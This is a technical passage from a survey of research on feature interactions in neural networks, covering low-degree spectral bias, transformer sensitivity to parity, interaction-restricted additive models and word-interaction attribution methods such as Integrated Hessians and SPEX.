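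The output is x₂x₃ if x₁ is 1, and x₃x₄ if x₁ is −1. Suppose x₂ is always 1 in training, so that x₂x₃ equals x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ equals x₁x₃. A network that favours low orders will learn the shorter terms and ignore x₂. When x₂ starts to vary, the mean squared error is then 1. It would be ¼ if training instead divided each coefficient equally between the shorter and the longer term.

In general, a network that fits the training data using only the shorter terms has an error equal to the influence of the fixed input, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms containing that input. For functions with outputs of ±1, the influence is the probability that flipping the input changes the output.

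Abbe and colleagues tested this prediction on a function of 11 inputs. Three inputs select a window of up to three others, and the output is the majority vote in that window. They fixed each of the eight non-selecting inputs in turn and averaged 40 runs. The errors of a fully connected network and a transformer closely matched the influences of the fixed inputs. MLP-Mixer, an image architecture without attention, had a weaker preference for low orders. With the sixth input fixed, it gave that input and the constant term equal weight, although the input did not help fit the training data.

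The data favoured neither function, so this is good evidence that the preference comes from the network and its training. But not all networks trained by gradient descent show this preference. Ordinary linear regression divides the weight equally between the constant and the fixed input. In linear networks, the preference for the constant appeared only as Abbe and colleagues added layers or reduced the initial weights.

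### Missing and false terms

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, measured full Walsh spectra during training. Their networks had ten on/off inputs, which have only 1,024 combinations, so they could calculate every coefficient after each pass through the data. The target was a sum of five Walsh terms with equal coefficients, one term for each order from one to five. They trained five-layer networks on 200 examples and averaged the results over 125 runs.

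The networks learned the low-order terms first and never learned the high-order ones. They also learned low-order terms that were absent from the target. At orders two and three, the error in the coefficients first fell and then rose, while the total strength of these terms kept increasing. The resulting functions were therefore low in order but not sparse, so evidence for one property shouldn't count as evidence for the other.

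The 200 examples contained enough information to find the right function. When Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute Walsh coefficients, the networks recovered all five terms. The penalty favours functions with few terms, whatever the order of those terms, so ordinary training had missed the high-order terms because of a bias against them.

Calculating this penalty exactly requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ inputs at every training step. For larger problems, Gorji and colleagues sum the coefficients in random groups and penalise the totals. On four real datasets, three of them about proteins, this improved predictions at nearly every dataset size they tried.

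### How low-order terms help gradient descent

Learning low-order terms can help gradient descent find which inputs belong to a higher-order term. Abbe and co-authors named this the staircase property in 2021.

Consider the target f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and a hidden unit that applies a nonlinear function σ to a bias plus w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with all three weights near zero. While the network's output is still close to zero, training to reduce squared error changes weight wᵢ in proportion to

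E[f(x) · σ′ · xᵢ]

where σ′ is the slope of σ at the unit's current input. At first, the slope is nearly the same for every input, so this average is proportional to the Walsh coefficient of xᵢ alone. Only x₁ has a term of its own, so only w₁ grows.

Once w₁ has grown, the slope depends on x₁. Since x₁ has only two values, the slope can be written as p + qx₁. The signal for w₂ is then

p · E[f(x)x₂] + q · E[f(x)x₁x₂]

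The first average is still zero, but the second is 1 because the target contains x₁x₂. So w₂ now grows too, unless q is zero. Once both weights are nonzero, the slope generally contains a multiple of x₁x₂, which produces a signal for w₃ from the term x₁x₂x₃.

Without the first two steps, the function is f = x₁x₂x₃. For a smooth σ and small weights, the signal for each weight is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. With a parity of ten inputs, it is roughly proportional to the product of the other nine weights, which is one billionth if each is 0.1. The network has to find all the inputs together because no smaller group of them is correlated with the output.

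In 2022, Abbe and co-authors proved that a version of the staircase property is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few inputs in the setting they studied. Learning gets harder as the missing step gets larger, because each extra input the network has to find at the same time multiplies the signal by another small weight. For example, after learning x₁, a network trained on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has to find three more inputs together.

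Larger initial weights do not solve the problem of parity in general. In their work on fixed inputs, Abbe and colleagues also prove a limit that depends on noise stability, the correlation between a function's output before and after each input is flipped with probability δ. For a parity of n inputs, noise stability is (1 − 2δ)ⁿ, which is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³ for 100 inputs and δ = 0.2. Training can improve on a constant guess by at most the fourth root of this number, about three in a million, times a factor that grows with the number of training steps and the square root of the network's size. The limit applies to fully connected networks trained with noisy gradients and large batches, when the data also contain irrelevant inputs and the initial weights don't favour any input.

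### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers have particular trouble with parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this using average sensitivity. For a function with outputs of ±1, average sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone.

Average sensitivity is closely related to order. Flipping input i reverses the sign of every Walsh term that contains it and leaves the other terms unchanged, so a quarter of the average squared change in output is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S containing i. Adding this up over all inputs counts each set once for every member:

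average sensitivity = Σ |S| f̂(S)²

For outputs of ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so this is the average order of the function's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients.

| Function | Average sensitivity for n inputs | For 101 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First input only | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 4 |
| Majority vote | about 0.8√n | 8 |
| Parity of all inputs | n | 101 |

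A transformer can compute the parity of all its inputs using weights that researchers have constructed by hand, but training doesn't produce such weights in practice. Hahn and Rofin attribute this to how transformers combine information. Attention takes weighted averages over the input, so changing one of n positions usually changes the result by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size, can magnify that small difference, but it then also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

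They prove that when a transformer computes a function with outputs of ±1, the average squared change in its output on long inputs after a tiny random change in its weights is at least the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is small in wide networks. For the parity of all inputs, this bound is close to 1, the same change as if the output became zero. For majority votes and parities of four inputs, the bound approaches zero as inputs get longer. Tiny weight changes can therefore make a transformer that computes a long parity compute something quite different, which makes it hard for training to reach such a transformer or stay there. In their experiments, the sensitivity to weight changes rose with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority.

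The obstacle applies when the transformer must compute the answer in one pass. If it can write down intermediate results, it can update a running parity one input at a time, and each update depends on only two values, the previous result and the next input. A limit on interactions within one pass therefore doesn't necessarily apply when a language model writes out its reasoning.

Noise in the training data can strengthen the preference for low orders. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean inputs. The transformers learned majority votes of three or five inputs, and some learned a parity of four inputs out of 20. They usually failed on random functions of a few inputs, even when their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

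Part of the reason is the noise in the data. If each bit is flipped with probability p, averaging the output given the noisy input multiplies the coefficient f̂(S) of each set S of k bits by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1, main effects keep 80% of their size and fourth-order terms keep 41%. The best prediction from noisy inputs is the sign of this average, which is often less sensitive than the original function. Any network that learns to predict well from noisy inputs may therefore predict wrongly on clean ones. Peters and colleagues also blame the transformers' own bias, but LSTMs, an older type of network with less of that bias, failed too.

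Recent theoretical work extends the idea of a low-degree bias to larger settings but does not measure the spectra of large trained models. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, assume such a bias and prove that it can help a network trained on many tasks recover the hidden variables that generated its data. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) hypothesizes that networks that generate data one element at a time share this bias. *Walshness* (2026), a study of networks that represent quantum states, links small fully connected networks to functions that low-order Walsh terms approximate well.

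### The middle-order bottleneck

Quanshi Zhang's group reports what looks like a different pattern. According to Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, networks represent interactions of low and high order strongly and those of middle order weakly. But "order" has another meaning in their work. They always measure a pair of features, and the order m is the number of other features present at the time:

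I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average of Δᵢⱼ(S) over all sets S of m other features

Here Δᵢⱼ(S) is the four-point contrast for features i and j with the features in S kept and the rest masked. "Context size" is a better name for m. To measure strength, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over pairs and inputs, then divide by the average of that result over all context sizes.

The curve was usually U-shaped, high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the features were present and low at around half. The first experiments used image classifiers and networks for tabular data. Images were divided into 16 × 16 patches, with the average pixel value as the baseline and the log-odds of the correct class as the output. The follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found the same shape in vision transformers, classifiers of 3D point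 clouds, and language models such as BERT. The shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end of training.

An interaction can be strong in a large context and still involve only a few features. The table gives the average contrast for two features in several functions of 11 features, so the context size runs from 0 to 9.

| Function | Size of the average contrast |
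| --- | --- |
| Product of the two features | 1 at every context size |
| Parity of all 11 features | 4 at every context size |
| OR of all 11 features | 1 at context size 0, otherwise 0 |
| AND of all 11 features | 1 at context size 9, otherwise 0 |
| At least 6 of the 11 features present | 1 at context sizes 4 and 5, otherwise 0 |

The product has order two and the parity has order 11, but both curves are flat. A combination of AND and OR patterns gives a U-shaped curve, and a vote decided near the halfway point gives an inverted U. The curve therefore shows how much of the input must be present for two features to interact, rather than how many features the interaction involves.

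The U-shape is consistent with the low-degree bias. A pair's Walsh coefficient is a quarter of its average contrast over all contexts, and most contexts contain about half of the other features. Weak interactions at middle context sizes therefore mean small pairwise Walsh coefficients, which fits a network dominated by main effects. The curve doesn't show the size of higher-order Walsh coefficients, because it averages the contrast over contexts before taking the absolute value.

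That averaging also creates a U-shape on its own, so even independent random outputs would show a clear middle-order bottleneck. With 12 features, as in one of the tabular datasets, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. If the network's outputs were independent random numbers, averaging the 252 contrasts would shrink their typical size by a factor of √252, or about 16, while the single contrasts at the two ends would stay as they were.

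The theoretical explanation from Deng and colleagues relies on the same arithmetic. They assume that the training signals from different contexts average to zero and derive a learning strength proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts of size m. Their theoretical curve closely matches the measured ones, but only after they replace the number of features n with a much smaller number, on the grounds that networks learn redundant features. Averaging the absolute contrasts over contexts would be a better test of whether networks really have trouble with middle-sized contexts.

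The strong interactions in large contexts also contribute little to the output. The first paper shows that the output is the sum of the single-feature effects and the values I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), each weighted by (n − 1 − m)/[n(n − 1)]. With many features, context sizes above 0.9n have about 1% of the total weight, while those below 0.1n have 19%.

### Changes in order during training

The same group has also studied how the order of interactions changes during training, this time using order to mean the number of features in the interacting set. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), Qihan Ren and colleagues describe two phases. An untrained network has mostly middle-order interactions, and the first phase removes most of these along with the high-order ones. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of steadily increasing order. Ren and colleagues link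 this phase to overfitting because the gap between training and test loss starts to widen at around the same time.

The second phase agrees with the spectra from Gorji and colleagues, in which low-order terms also appeared first. The link between overfitting and high orders fits their results less well, because their networks overfitted by adding false terms of orders two and three. A network can therefore overfit without high-order terms, though such terms may still be a common sign of overfitting.

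Deng and colleagues tried to change the balance directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss that discourages confident predictions based on interactions in chosen contexts. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Version | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large contexts penalised | 0.093 | 0.384 |
| Ordinary training | 0.004 | 0.580 |
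| Small contexts penalised | 0.004 | 0.761 |

Penalising large contexts also made networks better at classifying inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. On a census dataset, a five-layer network trained with this penalty classified 42% of such inputs correctly, compared with 38% after ordinary training and 7% when small contexts were penalised.

The gap in loss may also be smaller because the penalty makes the network less confident. Less confident mistakes produce a lower test loss, even if the network makes just as many. Deng and colleagues report that the versions ended up with similar test accuracy. The penalty is also less selective than its name implies. By their formula, the version meant for contexts containing more than 70% of the features puts about 70% of its weight on smaller contexts.

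### When data override the bias

Networks do learn high-order functions when few other functions fit the training data. The small parity network described earlier, for example, reached 100% accuracy on its ten-digit training sequences. If the training data contain all 1,024 possible inputs, only one function fits them, and a network that fits perfectly must have that function's spectrum. The bias towards low-order interactions matters when several functions fit the data.

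Some real tasks need more than the lowest orders. Gorji and colleagues calculated the exact spectrum of a dataset covering all 8,192 combinations of 13 on/off changes to a fluorescent protein. Among the 100 largest coefficients, orders three and four together mattered about as much as order one. They also fitted a short list of Walsh terms to part of the data, then removed them one by one. Predictions on new data were better when they removed the smallest terms first than when they removed the highest orders first.

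Changing a network's input can also lower the order of the task. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) studied Nim, in which players take turns removing tokens from heaps. A perfect player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every digit position has an even number of ones, which requires computing a parity over all the heaps. With a million examples of 20-heap games, a network given only the current board rarely found the right move. A network also given the previous board learned to find it, because the counts of ones were already even on that board and the network only had to correct those that the last move had made odd.

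A language model's training data rarely determine the orders of its interactions by themselves, because no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of the masked versions of a long passage. The model's outputs for the rest depend on how it generalises, so the biases of its architecture and training strongly affect the orders that researchers measure.

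## The accuracy lost by allowing only low-order interactions

If training favours low-order interactions, a model that cannot represent high-order ones should predict almost as well as an ordinary network. Researchers can test this by forbidding interactions above some order, training the restricted model on the same data and comparing the two models' accuracy. The comparison needs no masking, baseline or interaction index. However, it shows which interactions are useful for the task, and a trained network may contain others.

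### How the restricted models work

The most restricted models allow no interactions. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) built such a model by adding the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. The sum is the prediction in regression and usually a logit in classification. Agarwal and colleagues found that neural additive models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best earlier additive models, which used boosted trees.

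GA2M, short for generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, adds a function fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some or all pairs of features. Each function can be plotted as a heat map, although *BAM* (2026) notes that complex shapes are hard to interpret and restricts each one to an ellipse. Two common versions are the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which uses boosted trees, and NODE-GA2M, which uses decision trees smooth enough to train by gradient descent.

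There are too many higher-order sets of features to give each its own network. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) use an interaction detector to choose which sets to include. They first train an ordinary network and score sets of features with a higher-order version of ArchDetect, averaged over validation examples. Starting from single features, they score a larger set only if more than half of its subsets scored above a threshold, so they can skip most sets. They then train a new model, called SIAN, that sums the outputs of one small network per selected set.

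Ordinary training can leave part of a main effect in a pair's function, and purification then has to move it back. InstaSHAP, the later method from Enouen and Liu, avoids the problem by training on masked inputs. For each example x, it draws a random set S of features to keep and minimises

[v(x, S) − Σ f_T(x_T)]², with the sum over sets T inside S

where v(x, S) is the expected output given only the features in S. A term counts only when all its features are present. The function for x₁ therefore has to predict what x₁ reveals by itself, without help from the function for x₁ and x₂. InstaSHAP draws S with the same weights as Faith-SHAP, but Faith-SHAP fits new scores for every input, while InstaSHAP learns one function per set that works for all inputs.

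### Accuracy by order on tabular data

Enouen and Liu compared SIAN models of maximum order one, two, three and five with an ordinary network on seven datasets. Lower is better for mean squared error (MSE) and higher for AUC.

| Dataset | Measure | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appliance energy use | MSE | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
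| Bike rentals | MSE | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| Californian house prices | MSE | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | MSE | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song release year | MSE | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Hospital deaths | AUC | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection | AUC | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

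On five of the seven datasets, at least one restricted model beat the unrestricted network. Where interactions helped, pairwise interactions usually accounted for most of the gain. In the bike data, the most important interaction is between hour of day and whether it is a working day. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, while demand is steady through the afternoon on other days. That pair and the effect of temperature explain 84% of the variance. For appliance energy use, models with interactions did worse than the order-one model, which suggests overfitting.

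On the last two exceptions, songs and the Higgs boson, part of the gap between the order-five SIAN and the unrestricted network must come from how well the small networks in SIAN fit their functions. These had layers of 16, 12 and 8 units, whereas the unrestricted network had 256, 128 and 64. In Enouen and Liu's own results, NODE-GA2M, which has no interactions above order two, scored 0.806 on songs and 0.811 on the Higgs data. It beat the order-five SIAN on both and closed at least nearly half of the remaining gap. This weakens their inference that the two tasks involve important interactions above order five.

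The unrestricted network can also be a weak baseline. On bike rentals, its error of 0.374 was close to that of the order-one model. When Enouen and Liu used this dataset again for InstaSHAP, an ordinary network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.4% for an order-one model and 6.2% for a low-order model with interactions, so the earlier network was probably poorly trained. On a second dataset, where the task is to predict the type of tree cover on a plot of land, the order-one model was right 72.4% of the time, the ordinary network 80.4% and the low-order model 82.2%.

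Third-order terms sometimes help. Extending NODE-GA2M to selected feature triples reduced its error by 21% on Californian house prices, from 0.222 to 0.175, and by 5% on wine quality.

Larger benchmarks also find little loss from limiting interactions to pairs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested CoGA2M, a pairwise model, on 300 tabular datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification, and on average did slightly better than an ordinary network. Adding triples brought no significant improvement in the paper's initial experiments.

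But a pairwise model can match or beat an ordinary network on a task that needs much higher-order interactions, if the network also does poorly. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, trained an additive network that learns the order of each term. They tested it on Madelon, a synthetic dataset of 500 features, only a few of which are relevant, with many higher-order interactions among them. SCAN reached an AUC of 0.895, the pairwise EBM 0.818, and an ordinary network only 0.605. Someone who compared only the EBM and the ordinary network would wrongly conclude that pairwise interactions are enough.

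SCAN's lead on Madelon also depends partly on how it is trained. A version that allowed the same interaction orders, but lacked two training features that help it ignore irrelevant inputs, scored only 0.656. On four regression datasets, where irrelevant inputs are less of a problem, EBM's error was at most about 2% higher than SCAN's on three and lower on the fourth.

### The gap on images

For images, restricting interactions reduces accuracy much more. Enouen and Liu adapted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so that each term of the sum depends on either one patch of the image, a 2 × 2 block of patches, or a 3 × 3 block. They trained these models on photographs of birds from 200 species in 37 families.

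| Patches per term | Correct species | Correct family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| 9 | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| All (ordinary ResNet-50) | 65.0% | 81.8% |

Each block covers only neighbouring patches, so even the nine-patch model cannot combine a beak with a distant tail. The gap of 18 percentage points between the last two rows therefore does not establish that recognising birds takes interactions among more than nine patches. Enouen and Liu accept that the missing interactions could be either long-range or high-order, and that a better additive architecture might narrow the gap. A model that included every pair of patches, however far apart, would help to distinguish these explanations.

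An older result was more favourable to local features. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 to classify an image from small patches, ignoring each patch's position. This BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images when the patches were 33 × 33 pixels, and it matched AlexNet's accuracy when they were 17 × 17.

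The two results are hard to compare because one allows five guesses at an object and the other allows only one guess at a bird species. Their interpretation also depends on what counts as a feature. A BagNet adds up evidence from patches, so it has order one if the features are patches. But the network can combine the 1,089 pixels in a 33 × 33 patch in any way, so the same model can have interactions of order 1,089 if the features are pixels.

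### Penalising interactions in an ordinary network

Instead of building the restriction into the architecture, Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trains an ordinary network with a penalty on interactions. For a feature i and two training examples x and x̃, the penalty uses four outputs:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

Qᵢ is the four-point contrast between feature i and all the other features together. Main effects cancel, and so do interactions that don't involve feature i. For f = x₁x₂ and two examples x and x̃, Q₁ = (x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂). Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Qᵢ², so λ sets how strongly training discourages interactions. The penalty works for ReLU networks because it compares whole examples, which are usually far enough apart to lie in different linear regions of the network.

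When the features are independent, the average of Qᵢ² is four times the total variance of the functional ANOVA interactions that contain feature i. This is because, when f is written as a sum of its ANOVA terms, each of these interactions appears once for each of the four outputs, and the four appearances are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Averaging over features counts each interaction once for each feature it contains, so the penalty for a fourth-order interaction is twice that for a pairwise interaction with the same variance.

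Di Cecco varied λ for a small network trained on Californian house prices:

| λ | Test error (MSE) | Average Qᵢ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.470 | 0.0001 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 2%. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions the network learned were redundant.

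Another possible explanation is that many of the inputs lay where there are no data, which can happen with marginal draws. Two of the four inputs in Qᵢ combine features of two houses. A house with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco, for example, would be in the Pacific. Measuring Qᵢ only on pairs of similar houses would show how much such inputs contribute.

Di Cecco also tracked the average Qᵢ² of each feature during training to see which interactions are hardest to remove. In one run, latitude and longitude began with the highest values, 0.90 and 0.87, and the penalty reduced both more than 1,000-fold. Average household occupancy began with the lowest value, 0.011, but fell only sixfold and ended with the largest remaining interaction. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final values averaged 0.25 and ranged from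 −0.26 to 0.81. The size of an interaction in an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty will remove it.

An interaction's survival under a penalty is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Fully additive neural models of these house prices had errors of 0.38 to 0.39, compared with 0.28 for an unrestricted network with two hidden layers. Di Cecco attributes this gap mainly to the interaction between latitude and longitude, yet a strong penalty removed that interaction almost completely. Occupancy has a few extreme values, which can dominate an average of squares even if they matter for very few houses.

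Removing interactions can improve predictions on small datasets. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, a penalty of λ = 3 lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454 and did better in all ten runs, while cutting the measured interaction about tenfold. The best fully additive model beat the unrestricted network on three of six datasets, and halved the error on one of those three, where the task was to predict the strength of concrete. Additive and nearly additive models also beat the network in all but one comparison on three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients each.

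### Similar accuracy from different functions

The wine result illustrates why accuracy is weak evidence about mechanism. An additive model could predict wine quality better than the network because the network had learned interactions that made its predictions worse. Measuring those interactions directly would have shown that the network was not additive.

When features are correlated, leaving out an interaction can reduce accuracy very little even if the network uses it. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂ for two on/off features that are each on half the time and agree in 95% of the data. The best additive model explains about 95% of the output's variance, because it makes large errors only in the rare cases where the features differ. But relative to a baseline where both features are zero, the interaction accounts for the network's entire output.

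Classification accuracy is even less sensitive to missing interactions, because it counts only final decisions. For example, the earlier five-of-ten voting rule has high-order interactions, but an additive count of the clues, compared with a threshold, reproduces its decisions exactly.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. If a restricted model gets one case in a thousand wrong because it lacks an interaction, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the loss would be too small to notice.

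Dimitriadis and colleagues provide some evidence that models with similar benchmark rankings can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They removed a region from the training data of each of 22 regression datasets, then tested CoGA2M and LightGBM on the missing region. LightGBM is a boosted-tree model, not a neural network, but it can use higher-order interactions and performs well on the ordinary benchmark. The share of variance explained (R²) fell less for CoGA2M on 18 of the 22 datasets. Averaged across all 22, its drop was 0.25 smaller than LightGBM's, though two datasets account for more than half of that difference.

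Enouen and Liu propose a practical check on Shapley values that compares the network's accuracy with an additive model's. If the additive model predicts as well as the network, they consider Shapley explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. They also mention training the additive model to copy the network's predictions. A close match is better evidence than equal accuracy, because two equally accurate models can make different errors. But to show that the network itself is low-order, the copy would also have to match it on masked and unusual inputs.

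A gap in accuracy between a network and a pairwise model is more informative than a match. If the network's function had no interactions above order two, a pairwise model could in principle reproduce it and be just as accurate. A lasting gap is therefore evidence of higher-order interactions, provided the pairwise model is flexible enough and well trained. The songs and Higgs results show how hard it is to be sure that both conditions hold.

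### Exact explanations at low order

Even a model known to have only low-order interactions can be hard to explain exactly. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that consist of a sufficient set of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features guarantees that no allowed change to the others can alter the prediction. The aim is to find the smallest such set.

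Finding a sufficient explanation is fairly simple for an order-one model. Suppose the score is 3, a score below 0 would change the prediction, and changing each of four features could lower the score by at most 4, 1.5, 1 and 0.3. If the first feature is fixed, the others can lower the score by at most 2.8, which keeps it above 0, so that one feature is a sufficient explanation. Finding the largest possible drops requires a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. The number of calls to it grows linearly with the size of the model, but each call can be slow.

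This method fails for models with interactions because a value of x₂ that lowers one term may raise another, so the model's largest possible drop can be smaller than the sum of the largest drops in its terms. Refaeli and colleagues prove that for some constant order of interaction, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The class Σ₂ᵖ includes problems of deciding whether a set exists that works for every possible change to the remaining features. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve all such problems with a polynomial number of verifier calls. The constant in the theorem may be greater than two, so the theorem alone does not show that the problem is this hard for pairwise models.

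They also prove that the problem becomes tractable under either of two conditions. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency that lets each term use its own value for a shared feature. Suppose x₂ appears in two terms, whose values are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the explanation can omit x₂. Under the stricter definition, both terms could be −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the explanation might have to include x₂. The resulting explanation is still sufficient under the original definition but may be larger than necessary.

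The other condition is that the interactions divide the features into small separate groups. The method can then treat each group as a single term and find the smallest sufficient set exactly, again with a linear number of verifier calls. Low-order interactions do not always meet this condition. For example, the pairs x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₄ and so on have order two but link all the features into one group.

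In tests on nine tabular datasets with pairwise models, this second approach produced smaller explanations than two methods that remove features one by one. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, its explanations contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the other two methods.

Keeping the groups small can reduce accuracy. On bike rentals, models with small groups were 91.6% accurate at order two, 91.8% at order three and 93.0% at order four, but the search for explanations became much harder at order four. A model with every pair and no limit on group size was more accurate than the order-three model with small groups, at 92.3%.

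## Interactions between words in text classifiers and language models

Retraining a language model without high-order interactions would take a lot of computation, so researchers measure the interactions in the trained model. Early methods followed phrases through the network's internal calculations. Most newer methods mask words and use only the model's outputs.

### Phrase scores in sentiment models

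*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state. For a chosen phrase, the method splits the state after each word into a part that comes only from the phrase and a part that involves anything else. Where the network multiplies two sums, the method assigns products of phrase terms to the first part and products that mix phrase and context terms to the second.

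The network's S-shaped functions are harder to split, because tanh(y₁ + y₂) is not tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₂). Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs in every possible order and average the change that each one makes, as in the Shapley value. The share of y₁ is then

½[tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If y₁ comes from the phrase, y₂ comes from the context and both equal 1, the phrase gets a score of 0.48. It would have produced 0.76 alone, so the context still affects its score. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore treats contextual decomposition as a method that can only approximate a word's effect.

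Murdoch and colleagues measured negation by taking the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracting the scores of the negation and the words it negates. In an LSTM trained on film reviews, these differences clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. The LSTM also represented similar negations in similar ways. For example, "never fails" was among the phrases closest to "not bad".

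They then looked for reviews in which a third to two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. A good method should give the positive and negative passages different scores. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition reached 0.74, simple gradients 0.61 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. The test compares scores with human ratings of the passages, so it favours scores that match a reader's judgement, whether or not they reflect how the network works.

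In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended the method to other kinds of network and used it to build a tree of phrases. Their algorithm starts with single words and repeatedly adds a neighbouring word, giving priority to the additions that raise a phrase's score most. For "not very good", the tree shows "very good" as strongly positive before "not" reverses it. In one misclassified review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about the film's ordinariness as negative, and made its mistake only when it combined the two.

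The algorithm builds the tree using the score of the longer phrase minus the score of the shorter one. This difference includes the new word's own effect and would be nonzero even in an additive model, so it is not an interaction in the sense used here. The algorithm also joins only adjacent words, so it cannot pair "not" with a distant "bad" without including everything between them.

### What DistilBERT and the small network did differently

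Integrated Hessians can score the interaction between any two words, however far apart they are. In the comparison described at the start, DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, while a small convolutional network classified it as negative. DistilBERT classified 91% of held-out reviews correctly, compared with 82% for the convolutional network. Janizek and colleagues suggest that interactions such as negation help explain this gap.

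The interactions differ even more in size than in sign. Janizek and colleagues plot DistilBERT's interactions on a scale that runs to 0.4 and the convolutional network's on a scale that runs to 0.0015. If both outputs are in the same units, the convolutional network was nearly additive on this sentence and just summed the separate effects of the two negative words.

DistilBERT also had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interacted positively, as "bad" and "awful" did in the earlier example. These examples fit how people use the words, but nobody counted how often such interactions decided a prediction. Pretraining could have improved DistilBERT's accuracy in many other ways.

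### How SPEX searches for interactions

Integrated Hessians measures interactions only between pairs of words. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to detect interactions among larger groups. It finds the large Walsh coefficients without listing the candidate groups, and relies on most coefficients being close to zero.

In an invented example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" scores 1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 if only one is present. The word "impress" adds 0.5 when present. This function has three nonzero Walsh coefficients: 0.25 for the constant, −0.25 for "impress" and 1 for the pair "never" and "fails".

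SPEX gives each word a random binary label. Suppose the labels are 01 for "Her", 11 for "never" and "impress", and 10 for "acting", "fails" and "to". The labels determine four masks:

| Words to keep | Words kept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 1 |
| Second digit is 1 | Her, never, impress | −0.5 |
| First digit is 1 | acting, never, fails, to, impress | 1.5 |
| Digits differ | Her, acting, fails, to | −1 |

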